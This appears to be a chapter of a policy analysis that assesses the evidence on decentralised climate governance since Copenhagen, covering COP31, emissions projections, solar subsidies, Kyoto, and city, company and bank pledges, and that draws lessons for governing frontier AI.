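The climate treaties came under heavy strain in 2026. The United States is the world's second-largest emitter and has emitted more in total than any other country. It left the Paris Agreement during Donald Trump's first term, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and gave notice again in January 2025. The treaty requires a year's notice, so the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to a United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2025). The Trump administration then gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date of that exit.

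The other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement after Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, and the other 19 members of the G20 reaffirmed their support within weeks. Some American states also stepped up their own efforts when the federal government pulled back. This is perhaps the closest thing to evidence that polycentric governance can substitute for a global agreement. But the treaty still bound almost every other country and still defined the goal. With frontier AI, the American and Chinese governments would both be outside such a treaty.

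The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, after the longest talks in COP history. *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions* (Shales, 2026) notes that it was the first COP since Copenhagen to end without agreement on its main text. Turkey and Australia, which ran the summit together, had proposed an "Antalya Pact" with no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours.

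Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the European Union. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, they report that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance. But these countries refused a reference to a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, which Brazil had begun as a voluntary initiative. Several negotiators said they would block any formal decision that included voluntary initiatives. The coalition behind the roadmap wanted the treaty's backing, and other treaty members feared that an optional plan would become an obligation. Supporters of AI coalitions who hope to include their pledges in a later treaty could meet the same resistance.

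Outside the negotiations, coalitions made more progress. Carbon Brief counted about 80 countries behind a pledge to get 35% of their final energy use from electricity by 2035, while ECIU's *COP31*, a commentary from a British climate think tank, put the number at about 90. The UN's climate chief said in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) that the countries backing electrification made up around half of the world economy. ECIU also counted 27 countries that had committed, or were committing, to plans for moving away from fossil fuels.

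The collapse did less damage to the treaty than headlines suggested. The failed pact was a "cover decision", a political summary that the Paris Agreement does not require, and governments did adopt decisions on adaptation, finance and technology. The failure to agree on guidance for NDCs may matter more, because common rules make separate national targets comparable. That item goes automatically to the next summit. Some participants wanted to end the need for consensus, but the changes announced on 3 December did not go that far, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). Members of the Paris Agreement still face a second stocktake in 2028 and a new round of targets in 2030, whether or not they joined any of the coalitions in Antalya.

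## Whether global climate outcomes improved

Climate governance became more decentralised after Copenhagen, but that matters only if it improved climate outcomes. Judging whether it did requires comparing the measured outcome with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the shift. Researchers measure emissions and project warming carefully, but they know far less about the counterfactual, and people who credit the shift with success often leave it out.

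### Emissions have grown more slowly

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with climate goals in its annual Emissions Gap Report. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the October 2026 edition, the world emitted greenhouse gases in 2025 with the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016.

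If emissions had grown at the older rate for ten more years, they would have reached about 64 gigatonnes in 2025. The slowdown therefore amounts to around 5 gigatonnes a year, nearly as much as the United States emits. But the older trend is a poor counterfactual because it includes China's industrial boom in the 2000s, when global emissions grew by about 2.2% a year. Growth then dropped below 0.6% a year in the 2010s, according to figures in Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway as the boom faded.

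Global emissions are still higher than a decade ago. According to *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary on the blog Desdemona Despair, 63 countries cut their emissions over the decade by a total of 1.8 gigatonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by a total of 7.2 gigatonnes.

The slight fall in the latest emissions figures has little to do with governance. UNEP puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 about 0.1 gigatonnes below the 2024 total, with a margin of error of 5.5 gigatonnes either way, and a quieter wildfire year explains part of the difference. UNEP also raised its 2024 estimate from 57.7 to about 58.5 gigatonnes, a change several times larger than the fall.

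The Global Carbon Project expects CO2 emissions from fossil fuels to fall 0.4% in 2026. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the drop partly to solar and wind power and partly to the war with Iran, which cut oil use. The same researchers find that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

### Projected warming fell, then stopped falling

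To project warming, researchers estimate how existing policies will affect each large country's emissions over the next decade or so. They then assume that governments keep up a similar effort until 2100 and feed the total into a climate model. Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, does this for 40 governments. *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*, its press release from the 2025 climate summit, contains the figure that optimists quote most. Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to about 2.6°C ten years later.

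| Projected warming this century | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker: current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | – | 2.6°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: countries also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C | 2.2°C | 2.1°C |
| UNEP: current policies | just below 4°C | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
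| UNEP: countries meet their pledges in full | – | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP's figures for current policies are higher than Climate Action Tracker's, partly because the two groups report different probability levels. Climate Action Tracker gives a median, so warming is as likely to end up above the figure as below it. UNEP's headline figures are levels that warming has a 66% chance of staying under.

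Projected warming under current policies fell by 0.9°C between 2015 and 2021 and has made no net progress since, which the comparison between 2015 and 2025 does not show. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, puts the projection back at 2.7°C, where it stood from 2021 to 2024. Climate Action Tracker says that action has stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out.

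Even the small changes since 2024 had little to do with policy. The dip to 2.6°C came largely from a better way of modelling China's emissions up to 2100, and the return to 2.7°C mostly from updated historical data. The latest figure has a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C, which is wider than the whole fall since 2015. Part of that uncertainty is presumably about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which would shift the 2015 and 2026 figures in the same direction. The fall is therefore more certain than the range suggests, though its size is still approximate.

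### Promises and delivery

Governments have promised much less than their shared goal requires. About two thirds of countries have submitted new climate targets. If those countries fully meet their targets, global emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level. The lowest pathway UNEP considers still possible requires a 45% cut, and warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* reports that the pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming.

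Under current pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 gigatonnes a year above UNEP's new pathway. They would be 25 gigatonnes above the 1.5°C pathway that UNEP used in 2025. The gap looks nine gigatonnes smaller because UNEP replaced a pathway that assumed cuts from 2020 with one that allows more warming and starts from 2025.

A second gap separates what governments promise from what their policies will deliver. In 2025 UNEP estimated that countries were on course to overshoot their 2030 targets by 5 gigatonnes of emissions a year, or by 7 including the targets that depend on foreign aid. Each figure would shrink by about 2 gigatonnes once the United States left the Paris Agreement, because the American target would no longer count. The gap would therefore narrow without any cut in emissions. A score based on the share of AI commitments that signatories keep would likewise improve when the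 worst performers left.

Countries set their own climate targets, and some choose easy ones, so the rate at which they meet them is weak evidence of how much effort they are making. Tandon and Keating report that UNEP expects Turkey and Russia to beat their targets under existing policies, while Britain and Canada look likely to miss theirs.

### Accounting for the one-degree fall

The move to self-set targets and many separate schemes cannot be credited with the whole fall in projected warming, from 3.6°C to 2.6°C, because part of it came from changes in method. Such changes account for most of the last 0.1°C of the fall in Climate Action Tracker's projections, which leaves about 0.9°C. UNEP's projections also fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, and UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that to method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) adds that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C.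 There were presumably other revisions between 2015 and 2021, when most of the fall happened. The best way to remove their effect would be to run the policies of 2015 through the model of 2026, because comparing published figures does not separate changes in method from changes in policy.

Slower economic growth can also leave emissions below forecasts. If researchers in 2015 expected the world economy to grow by 3.5% a year for a decade and it grew by 3%, it would end up about 5% smaller than expected. With the same technology, it would also emit about 5% less, even if no government had acted on climate change. These numbers are only illustrative, but the 2020 pandemic did shrink the world economy, and nobody had included it in a forecast.

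The rest is due to cheaper technology, national policy and the treaty, whose effects overlap. For example, a country that builds 100 solar farms might have built only 10 at 2010 panel prices, 40 without its subsidy, or 70 without a climate target. Cheap panels then account for 90 of the farms, the subsidy for 60 and the target for 30. These add up to 180 because many of the farms needed more than one of the three causes. A minister who credits the target with 30 farms and a critic who credits cheap panels with 90 are therefore both right.

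### Who made solar power cheap

UNEP reports in its 2026 summary that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and battery prices fell by a similar proportion. These changes are probably the biggest reason projections improved. At first they look like luck, or at least like something that happened outside climate governance.

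But governments had paid for much of it. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% each time the world's total production doubled. The world had roughly 1 gigawatt of solar power in 2000 and more than 1,000 in 2022, which is about ten doublings. Ten cuts of 20% in a row bring the price down to about 11% of the original. So people who bought panels while they were expensive helped make them cheap for later buyers.

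The early buyers were responding to subsidies from their own governments. Japan began supporting rooftop panels in 1994. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. This was many times the wholesale price, and households paid for it through their electricity bills. Spain, Italy and others adopted versions of the German scheme. Chinese companies built factories to supply these markets, with help from local governments that wanted jobs and exports, and China later became the biggest buyer.

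In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) broke down the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 into changes such as better efficiency, cheaper silicon and larger factories. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that created a market and most of the rest to publicly funded research.

No treaty required Germany to buy solar panels or China to make them. Governments copied each other's subsidies and otherwise adjusted through the market, sometimes badly, as when the United States and the European Union put tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012 and 2013. The solar case is the best evidence for polycentric governance in the climate record, because many governments acting for their own reasons achieved something that a negotiated plan might never have delivered. The Kyoto Protocol still played some part, since Germany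 had a demanding target under it and the hope of meeting that target helped to justify the expense.

Solar power spread in this way because one country's efforts made the next country's cheaper. Testing frontier AI is partly similar, since a government institute that publishes a good test for dangerous abilities makes testing cheaper for every other government. But each developer that holds back makes it more profitable for the others to continue.

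### What national policies achieved

Researchers have better tools for judging national policies than treaties, because they can compare countries that adopt a policy with countries that do not. The usual method is difference-in-differences. If transport emissions fall by 8% in a country that raises its fuel tax and by 3% in similar countries that do not, the estimated effect of the tax is the difference, five percentage points. The method assumes that emissions would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the tax.

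Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) applied an extended form of this method to about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They used software to find large, sudden falls in emissions that economic conditions and trends in the comparison countries could not explain, then checked which policies had been introduced at around that time. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* reports 63 successful policy interventions, which together cut CO2 emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 gigatonnes.

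The successes tended to combine several policies. Britain cut emissions from electricity with a minimum carbon price, subsidies for renewables and a plan to close its coal plants. The United States cut transport emissions with tax incentives and efficiency standards. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws the same lesson from the study and adds that carbon prices have not consistently cut electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because the prices were too low.

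The 63 successes among 1,500 policies do not mean that 96% of the policies failed. One success can involve several policies, and a search for sudden drops will miss gradual effects, such as those of a building code that saves a little more energy each year. Still, even the upper estimate of 1.8 gigatonnes is only about 3% of what the world emits in one year.

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, found a far bigger effect. They compared the number of climate laws in each of 133 countries with its emissions between 1999 and 2016, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. Each new law was associated with a 0.78% drop in CO2 per unit of economic output over its first three years, and a 1.79% drop after that. On these estimates, climate laws lowered global CO2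 emissions by 5.9 gigatonnes in 2016.

The studies differ partly because they measure different things: one counts only sharp breaks in 41 countries, while the other averages over every law in 133. But the larger estimate also comes from a weaker design. A public that worries more about the climate may elect a government that passes climate laws, and may also buy smaller cars and insulate its houses. A study that counts laws would then credit them with changes that voters were making anyway. The safest conclusion is that national policies did reduce emissions and that their total effect lies somewhere between these two estimates, which are far apart.

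These results support one part of the polycentric argument, since separate governments made progress within their own territory without being ordered to. They do not show whether those governments would have acted without a treaty. A parliament may pass a climate law because its voters want one, because it has a target to meet, or because the prime minister needs something to announce at an upcoming summit.

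### What the Kyoto Protocol achieved

Researchers can test the Kyoto Protocol in a way they cannot test the Paris Agreement, because Kyoto left many countries without targets. Most of the studies use a synthetic control. To estimate what Germany's emissions would have been without Kyoto, for example, researchers combine several countries that had no target, weighted so that the mix closely tracks Germany in the years before the treaty. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

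Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, built such comparisons for individual countries with targets and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the emissions of the major ones. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalised version of the method and estimated that emissions in the countries with targets were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. The results may differ because of noise. A mild winter or a closed steelworks can hide an effect of a few per cent in one country, but the effect is easier to see in an average over many.

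Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with targets by about 7%. The carbon footprint of those countries, which also counts emissions from producing the goods they import, did not fall, because part of the pollution had moved abroad. Ostrom warned of this leakage in connection with local policies, but it also occurs under a treaty that binds only some countries.

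The Kyoto Protocol, a binding treaty with weak enforcement and partial membership, cut emissions by between 0% and 7% in the countries it bound, and perhaps not at all worldwide. This weakens the case for fixing decentralised climate policy by returning to binding targets. If a global AI safety agreement performed like Kyoto, polycentric governance would not need to achieve much to match it.

### Why nobody can isolate the Paris Agreement

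Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement at about the same time, so there is no similar group of countries outside it for comparison. Solar power became cheap in the same years, and national laws and voluntary coalitions multiplied. No data set separates the effect of the treaty from that of the decentralised action.

Comparing members with each other does not solve the problem, because each country writes its own target. A government that already plans to close its coal plants can promise a large cut without changing its plans. Countries with tougher targets would therefore tend to cut emissions faster even if the targets had no influence.

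*Is the Paris Agreement effective?* (Raiser et al., 2020) is a systematic map of the research on that question. Because most countries' first targets had barely begun to apply in 2020, none of the studies it covered could measure results. They had to examine the treaty's design, reason from the record of older agreements or model future emissions.

People close to the process are nevertheless confident that the Paris Agreement helped. Niklas Höhne, of one of the institutes behind Climate Action Tracker, said in the 2025 press release that the agreement had prompted investment and reforms that "would simply not have happened without it". UNEP called the treaty "pivotal". They know the history well and may be right, but their evidence is a comparison between 2015 and 2025, which also reflects everything else that changed in those ten years.

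The most direct evidence on how well the treaty's own process works is less favorable. The latest round of national targets, for 2035, has closed, and Climate Action Tracker still projects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. UNEP found in 2025 that the new targets did not narrow the 2030 emissions gap, and that only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had strengthened their 2030 targets. It did find some narrowing of the gap for 2035. This is only one round, and it came in a bad period for international cooperation. Still, it achieved little, which matters because pledge-and-review is the part of the treaty that AI proposals most often copy.

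The American withdrawal is a poor test of the treaty's effect on emissions. Climate Action Tracker calculates that dropping the United States' targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming, but this figure only reflects removing the pledge from the total, whether or not the United States would have kept it. UNEP raised its projection for American emissions in 2030 by a gigatonne, mainly because of reversals in domestic policy. But the president who made those reversals also left the treaty, and he would very likely have made them without leaving.

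### The optimistic and the sceptical case

There is a strong case for optimism that doesn't depend on knowing how much the treaty contributed. Projected warming fell by 0.9°C in about six years, which would prevent a great deal of suffering if the reduction holds. Clean technology outperformed forecasts, and governments have passed laws with measurable effects. The system also withstood a serious setback. UNEP found in 2025 that lower projected emissions in China and several other countries would more than offset the American increase by 2030. It expected China's emissions to peak in 2025 because renewable power there was growing faster than electricity demand. Climate Action Tracker, whose assessments are usually pessimistic, thinks global emissions could be about to peak.

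On this view, there is no need to separate the treaty's effect from that of decentralised action, because governments never had to choose between them. They used both, and the combined results were better than projected in 2015.

Sceptics judge progress by total global emissions, because the total determines warming. Annual emissions are about 5 gigatonnes higher than a decade ago. CO2 accumulates, so slowing the growth of emissions limits warming less than cutting them would. UNEP estimates that every five years at the present level add about 200 gigatonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by roughly 0.1°C. Governments can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot.

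Progress on paper stopped in 2021, before the American reversal, and the 2035 targets did not restart it. The largest cause of the earlier progress was cheap solar power, and the subsidies that helped make it cheap began under Kyoto or earlier. A sceptic could therefore accept all the optimist's figures and still deny that the move to self-set pledges caused the progress.

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, as optimists argue, but by less than the headline figure of one degree. Sceptics have the stronger case about the causes, since most of the fall came from technology and national policy. The treaty's contribution is unknown and could range from very little to a substantial share of those national policies. Supporters of polycentric governance can fairly cite the solar subsidies, but not the whole fall in projected warming, because a climate treaty was in force throughout.

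Judging AI governance in the same way would be harder still. Climate researchers have a broadly accepted annual emissions total, a few decades of data, and several independent groups that project the consequences. Nobody publishes an equivalent total for the risk from frontier AI. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, supporters and critics of the existing arrangements would disagree about whether the arrangements or luck deserved the credit, and they would have no earlier projection, like those made for the climate in 2015, to compare the outcome with.

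## What cities, companies and coalitions delivered

Supporters of polycentric climate governance often point to the thousands of cities, companies and banks that have promised to cut emissions without a treaty obliging them to. The largest group is the Global Covenant of Mayors, whose 13,830 local governments serve about one in seven people worldwide. The Global Covenant of Mayors (2025) estimated that its members could cut emissions by 4.5 gigatonnes a year by 2050, and that committed cities could close the gap between national targets and a 1.5°C pathway. These projections assume that the cities meet their own targets.

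### Three questions about a pledge

A pledge lowers global emissions only if the cut would not have happened anyway, nobody else has already counted it, and whoever made the pledge keeps it. A supermarket chain that promises to halve its emissions from lighting, for example, may have already planned to buy the bulbs that would achieve this.

Adding up national, city and company pledges can count the same emissions cuts more than once. Suppose a government promises to cut its country's emissions by 20 million tonnes and expects 5 million of that to come from the largest city. The city promises 8 million. A company there promises 2 million, which the city has already included in its 8 million. The three pledges add up to 30 million tonnes, but they can deliver at most 23 million, because only 3 million of the city's cut goes beyond the national plan. Even that extra 3 million may disappear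 if the government sees that it is ahead of its target and relaxes a rule somewhere else. The country then cuts 20 million tonnes, as it would have done without the city's and company's pledges.

*Correcting course* (Lui et al., 2021) estimated how much 17 major climate initiatives, chosen from a list of over 300, would add to national policy, allowing for overlaps. Together they could lower emissions in 2030 by 18 to 21 gigatonnes, to between 39 and 44. But the estimate assumes that every initiative fully meets its goal and that no government or company does less elsewhere as a result. The world emitted about 58 gigatonnes in 2025, so reaching even 44 by 2030 would take cuts of more than 5% a year.

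### Cities

Researchers know most about the European branch of the Covenant, whose members promise to go beyond the European Union's own target and to report their progress every two years. *Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?* (Angel Hsu and others, Carbon Brief, 2020) summarises an early assessment, which found that about 60% of the 1,066 cities it could assess were on track for their 2020 targets. But the network had more than 10,000 members, and most of the others had not reported enough data to be assessed. Of the assessed cities, 432 were cutting emissions faster than their country as a whole. The rest were not, so national policy may explain much of their progress.

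*Predicting European cities' climate mitigation performance using machine learning* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fills gaps in cities' emissions reporting with a model trained on the emissions that cities did report. The model uses population, income, weather and maps of fossil fuel use to estimate yearly emissions for more than 90,000 local areas.

| Local governments in Europe | Average yearly change in CO2 per person, 2001–2018 |
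|---|---|
| Covenant members that reported emissions | −1.3% |
| Covenant members that did not report | +0.2% |
| Non-members | +0.2% |

Members that never reported did no better than places that never joined. Reporting may not have caused the cuts, since cities that report also tend to have started on climate policy earlier. Members were also much larger than non-members, averaging about 33,000 inhabitants against 4,400. In Britain, where the national government has required local climate plans, non-members seem to have outperformed members. Cities with tougher targets cut emissions more slowly in the 2020 assessment but faster in the later one.

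C40, the network of large cities, should be a favourable case, because it selects its members and requires a climate plan and regular reports. In *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025) compared 43 members with about 750 other cities in OECD countries between 2002 and 2018. They used independent estimates of each city's emissions rather than the cities' own figures, and found no significant effect of membership. Using one method, they estimated a cut of 0.17 million tonnes a year, with a range from a cut of 1.19 million to a rise of 0.86 million. The average member emits about 33 million tonnes, so the study can't exclude a saving of 3% or 4%, but it makes a large one unlikely.

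Emissions dipped in the year before some cities joined C40, perhaps because they were trying to qualify or because cities already cutting emissions were more likely to apply. Either way, comparing members with non-members only after joining would miss this dip. Interviews in Copenhagen and Bogotá suggested that C40 helped both cities raise or maintain their ambitions and gave them publicity, but did little to help them carry out their plans. Copenhagen's emissions fell faster than expected partly because Denmark expanded wind power and biomass nationwide, but the city was still waiting for changes to national energy taxes that its plan relied on.

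### Companies

Most corporate emissions targets are for 2030 or later, but some have already come due. Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 missed their targets, and 320 published nothing to show whether they had met theirs. The success rate was therefore 88% among companies that disclosed a result, but 61% among all 1,041. The pandemic may also have helped companies meet their targets by cutting travel and production in 2020.

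Few people noticed when companies missed their emissions targets. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed. Only 26 acknowledged falling short, and just 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". The press covered three of the 88 failures. Share prices, media sentiment and environmental ratings showed no significant reaction. But announcing a new target brought wide coverage and better ratings, so a company could get most of the benefit before cutting any emissions.

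### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks lend to the companies that build coal mines and solar farms, so a promise from banks could in principle affect thousands of companies. In 2021 the UN Environment Programme's finance arm launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had to set interim targets, name the sectors they would address first, and report on progress. Nearly 150 banks belonged at its peak.

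Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested the promise against confidential loan records from the European Central Bank. They compared how members and other banks changed their lending to polluting sectors, controlling for changes in companies' demand for credit. Members did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, and the estimates rule out a reduction of more than 2.6%. They also did not lend more to renewable power projects. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. Members' environmental and social ratings improved after they joined. The study covers only European banks and the first few years of a commitment that runs to 2050, but the interim targets were meant to prompt early action.

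The Net-Zero Banking Alliance fell apart after Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024. Six big American banks had left by the following January, and large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Market Forces, an Australian campaign group, reports in *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025) that the remaining members voted in April 2025 to replace their 1.5°C commitment with "well below 2°C" and to loosen reporting rules. The alliance still paused its work in August and closed on 3 October, after another vote.

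The collapse has two compatible explanations. Insurance Journal (2025) reported American lawmakers' allegations that membership broke competition law, which made staying a legal risk. Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, said in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) that banks outside the United States were growing nervous too, because the alliance was about to require detailed transition plans. A bank about to face new costs will find it easier to leave when a powerful government objects to its staying.

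Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a report by campaign groups, found that the 65 largest banks committed $508 billion in 2025 to companies expanding fossil fuel production, 27% more than in 2024. The alliance's closure should not be blamed for much of this rise, because if members had not been lending less than other banks, the alliance had barely constrained them.

### The Johannesburg partnerships

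Governments had tried large-scale voluntary action before. At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, they promoted partnerships among states, companies, charities and UN agencies to work on problems such as water, energy and health. Several hundred of these partnerships registered with the United Nations.

Pattberg and Widerberg (2016), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report on 340 partnerships at least five years after they began. About 38% had produced little or no measurable output. Many of the others were doing work unrelated to their stated goals. In total, 211 of the 340 were inactive, had no output or were not doing what they had set out to do.

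A review by the International Civil Society Centre, quoted in a paper by Friends of Governance (an informal group of governments at the UN), blamed vague goals and a lack of monitoring. In Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* (2015), Andrew Jordan and Harro van Asselt stressed that voluntary initiatives often fail quietly once states withdraw their support, and gave the Johannesburg partnerships as an example.

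Some partnerships elsewhere have worked well. Pattberg and Widerberg single out Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber. Gavi gets most of its money from governments, while the Forest Stewardship Council sends auditors into forests and has a label that helps owners sell their wood. Most of the Johannesburg partnerships lacked such advantages.

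### American states after the federal exit

When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the United States Climate Alliance the same day. About two dozen states eventually joined and promised to keep working towards the American target. The group was still operating when Trump began the second withdrawal.

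California has the longest record. A 2006 law required the state to bring its emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020, and it did so in 2016. Another law requires a further 40% cut by 2030. In 2025, while the federal government was hostile to climate policy, the legislature extended the state's carbon market to 2045.

Keeping a target is easier than meeting it, though. California emitted about 371 million tonnes in 2022 and has to reach roughly 259 million by 2030, which requires cuts of more than 4% a year. Its emissions fell by about 2.4% a year between 2016 and 2022. The alliance may also have made little difference to some members, since states whose voters care about the climate were the most likely to join. Texas never joined, yet it produces more wind power than any other state because wind is cheap there.

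The federal government could also take away some of the states' powers. In June 2025 Trump signed a congressional resolution that cancelled California's permission to set stricter emission standards for cars. Later that year Pennsylvania, without any order from Washington, agreed in a budget deal to drop its plan to join the north-eastern states' carbon market.

Even so, the state policies lasted far better than the banks' promises, probably because they were laws. A governor has to persuade the legislature to abandon California's 2030 target, whereas a bank could leave the alliance by sending a letter. American states can also tax, fine and sue, with courts to back them. The policies' survival is good evidence that smaller governments can carry on without the national government, but weak evidence for purely voluntary action.

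### The governments behind voluntary action

Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed research published since 2015 that used the idea of polycentric governance to study climate policy. They found 86 articles and coded the 28 that offered evidence on cutting emissions and dealt with at least one of four topics: the role of the state, the spread of local action, local democratic preferences, and power. Most compared a few cases or described a single one, often in Europe. None examined the global scale.

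Twelve of the 28 studies dealt mainly with the state. National governments set targets that guided others, offered incentives, punished non-compliance and paid for local projects. Tuhkanen and Vulturius found that government inaction encouraged greenwashing, in which companies advertise climate action that achieves little. Furumo and Lambin, who studied tropical deforestation, thought companies could partly fill the state's role by regulating themselves, but only where the central government already had some minimum capacity.

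The review partly supports Ostrom's argument about learning. Local projects spread when people shared what they knew, and networks such as C40 helped them do it. But Wurzel and colleagues saw a tension between copying other cities' best ideas and competing with them for investment in green jobs. AI developers would face a worse version of this problem, because what one company learns about making a model safe may also help a rival sell its own model.

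Kellner and colleagues chose the role of the state as one of their four topics, so it was bound to feature in their results. They left out performance, so their review explains how decentralised governance works but not how much it cuts emissions. They list whether companies and local governments can substitute for the state's responsibilities at all as a question for future research. Scholars who have studied polycentric climate governance for years therefore regard substitution as an open question even within a single country.

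### Reporting, backing and benefit

Public reporting was associated with better results among European cities, and its absence with failure among the Johannesburg partnerships. But the banks also had to report, and they did not change their lending. The difference may be that outsiders can estimate a city's emissions independently, while almost nobody outside a bank can see its loans. Companies' missed targets show that disclosure also works only if investors, customers or regulators react to it.

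State backing seems to matter more. Cities did well where national governments were cutting emissions, and California's targets lasted because a legislature had written them into law. A UN agency supported the banks but could not protect them from American lawmakers. State backing does not guarantee results, though, as Pennsylvania's retreat shows.

Direct benefits explain much of the rest. European cities whose plans concentrated on energy efficiency, which saves money, cut emissions faster. Banks got the better rating just by joining, but keeping their promise would have lost them business to banks that had made none.

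For frontier AI, this suggests that voluntary arrangements will work better for testing models and sharing warnings, which can benefit participating companies, than for restraint. A developer that holds back a profitable model is in much the same position as a bank that refuses to lend to an oil company. Laws could change those incentives, as they did for emitters in California, but only for the developers they cover.

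## Whether partial participation lowers the risk

Any arrangement short of a global agreement starts with only some of the actors, and a few may never join. Partial participation works fairly well in climate policy, because every tonne that a willing country cuts lowers total emissions. It may work less well for frontier AI, to a degree that depends on how separate efforts combine and how the holdouts (the actors who stay outside) respond when the others become more careful.

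### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also equal the smallest or the largest contribution. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n actors and X is the amount everybody enjoys. The last row adds threshold problems, where everybody suffers a loss unless total contributions reach some level T.

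| Type | Formula | Example | If one of ten equal actors contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | X is 10% smaller |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease | X is zero |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Inventing a vaccine | X stays the same |
| Threshold | No loss if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, full loss otherwise | Keeping a fish stock above the level at which it collapses | Depends on how far the others are above T |

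Incentives to contribute are better in weakest-link problems than in additive ones, even though weakest-link problems sound hopeless for a partial coalition. Someone who slacks off lowers the amount that he himself enjoys, so he cannot free ride. Hirshleifer concluded that people come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an additive one, and fall furthest short with a best-shot good. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that free riding increases in this order.

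Smallpox eradication is the great success of this type. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), estimates that the programme cost about $100 million and saves about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating too. Even so, some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease alone, rich ones gave little beyond their compulsory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed.

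AI developers lack the incentive that the last country with smallpox had. A developer that skimps on safety may gain customers or a lead over its rivals, and it bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Hirshleifer (1985) showed that two people who share a weakest-link good end up with the amount that the less willing of them prefers, because the other has no reason to contribute more. If AI safety were purely a weakest-link problem, careful developers would gain nothing by being more careful than the least careful one.

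### Nine careful developers and one holdout

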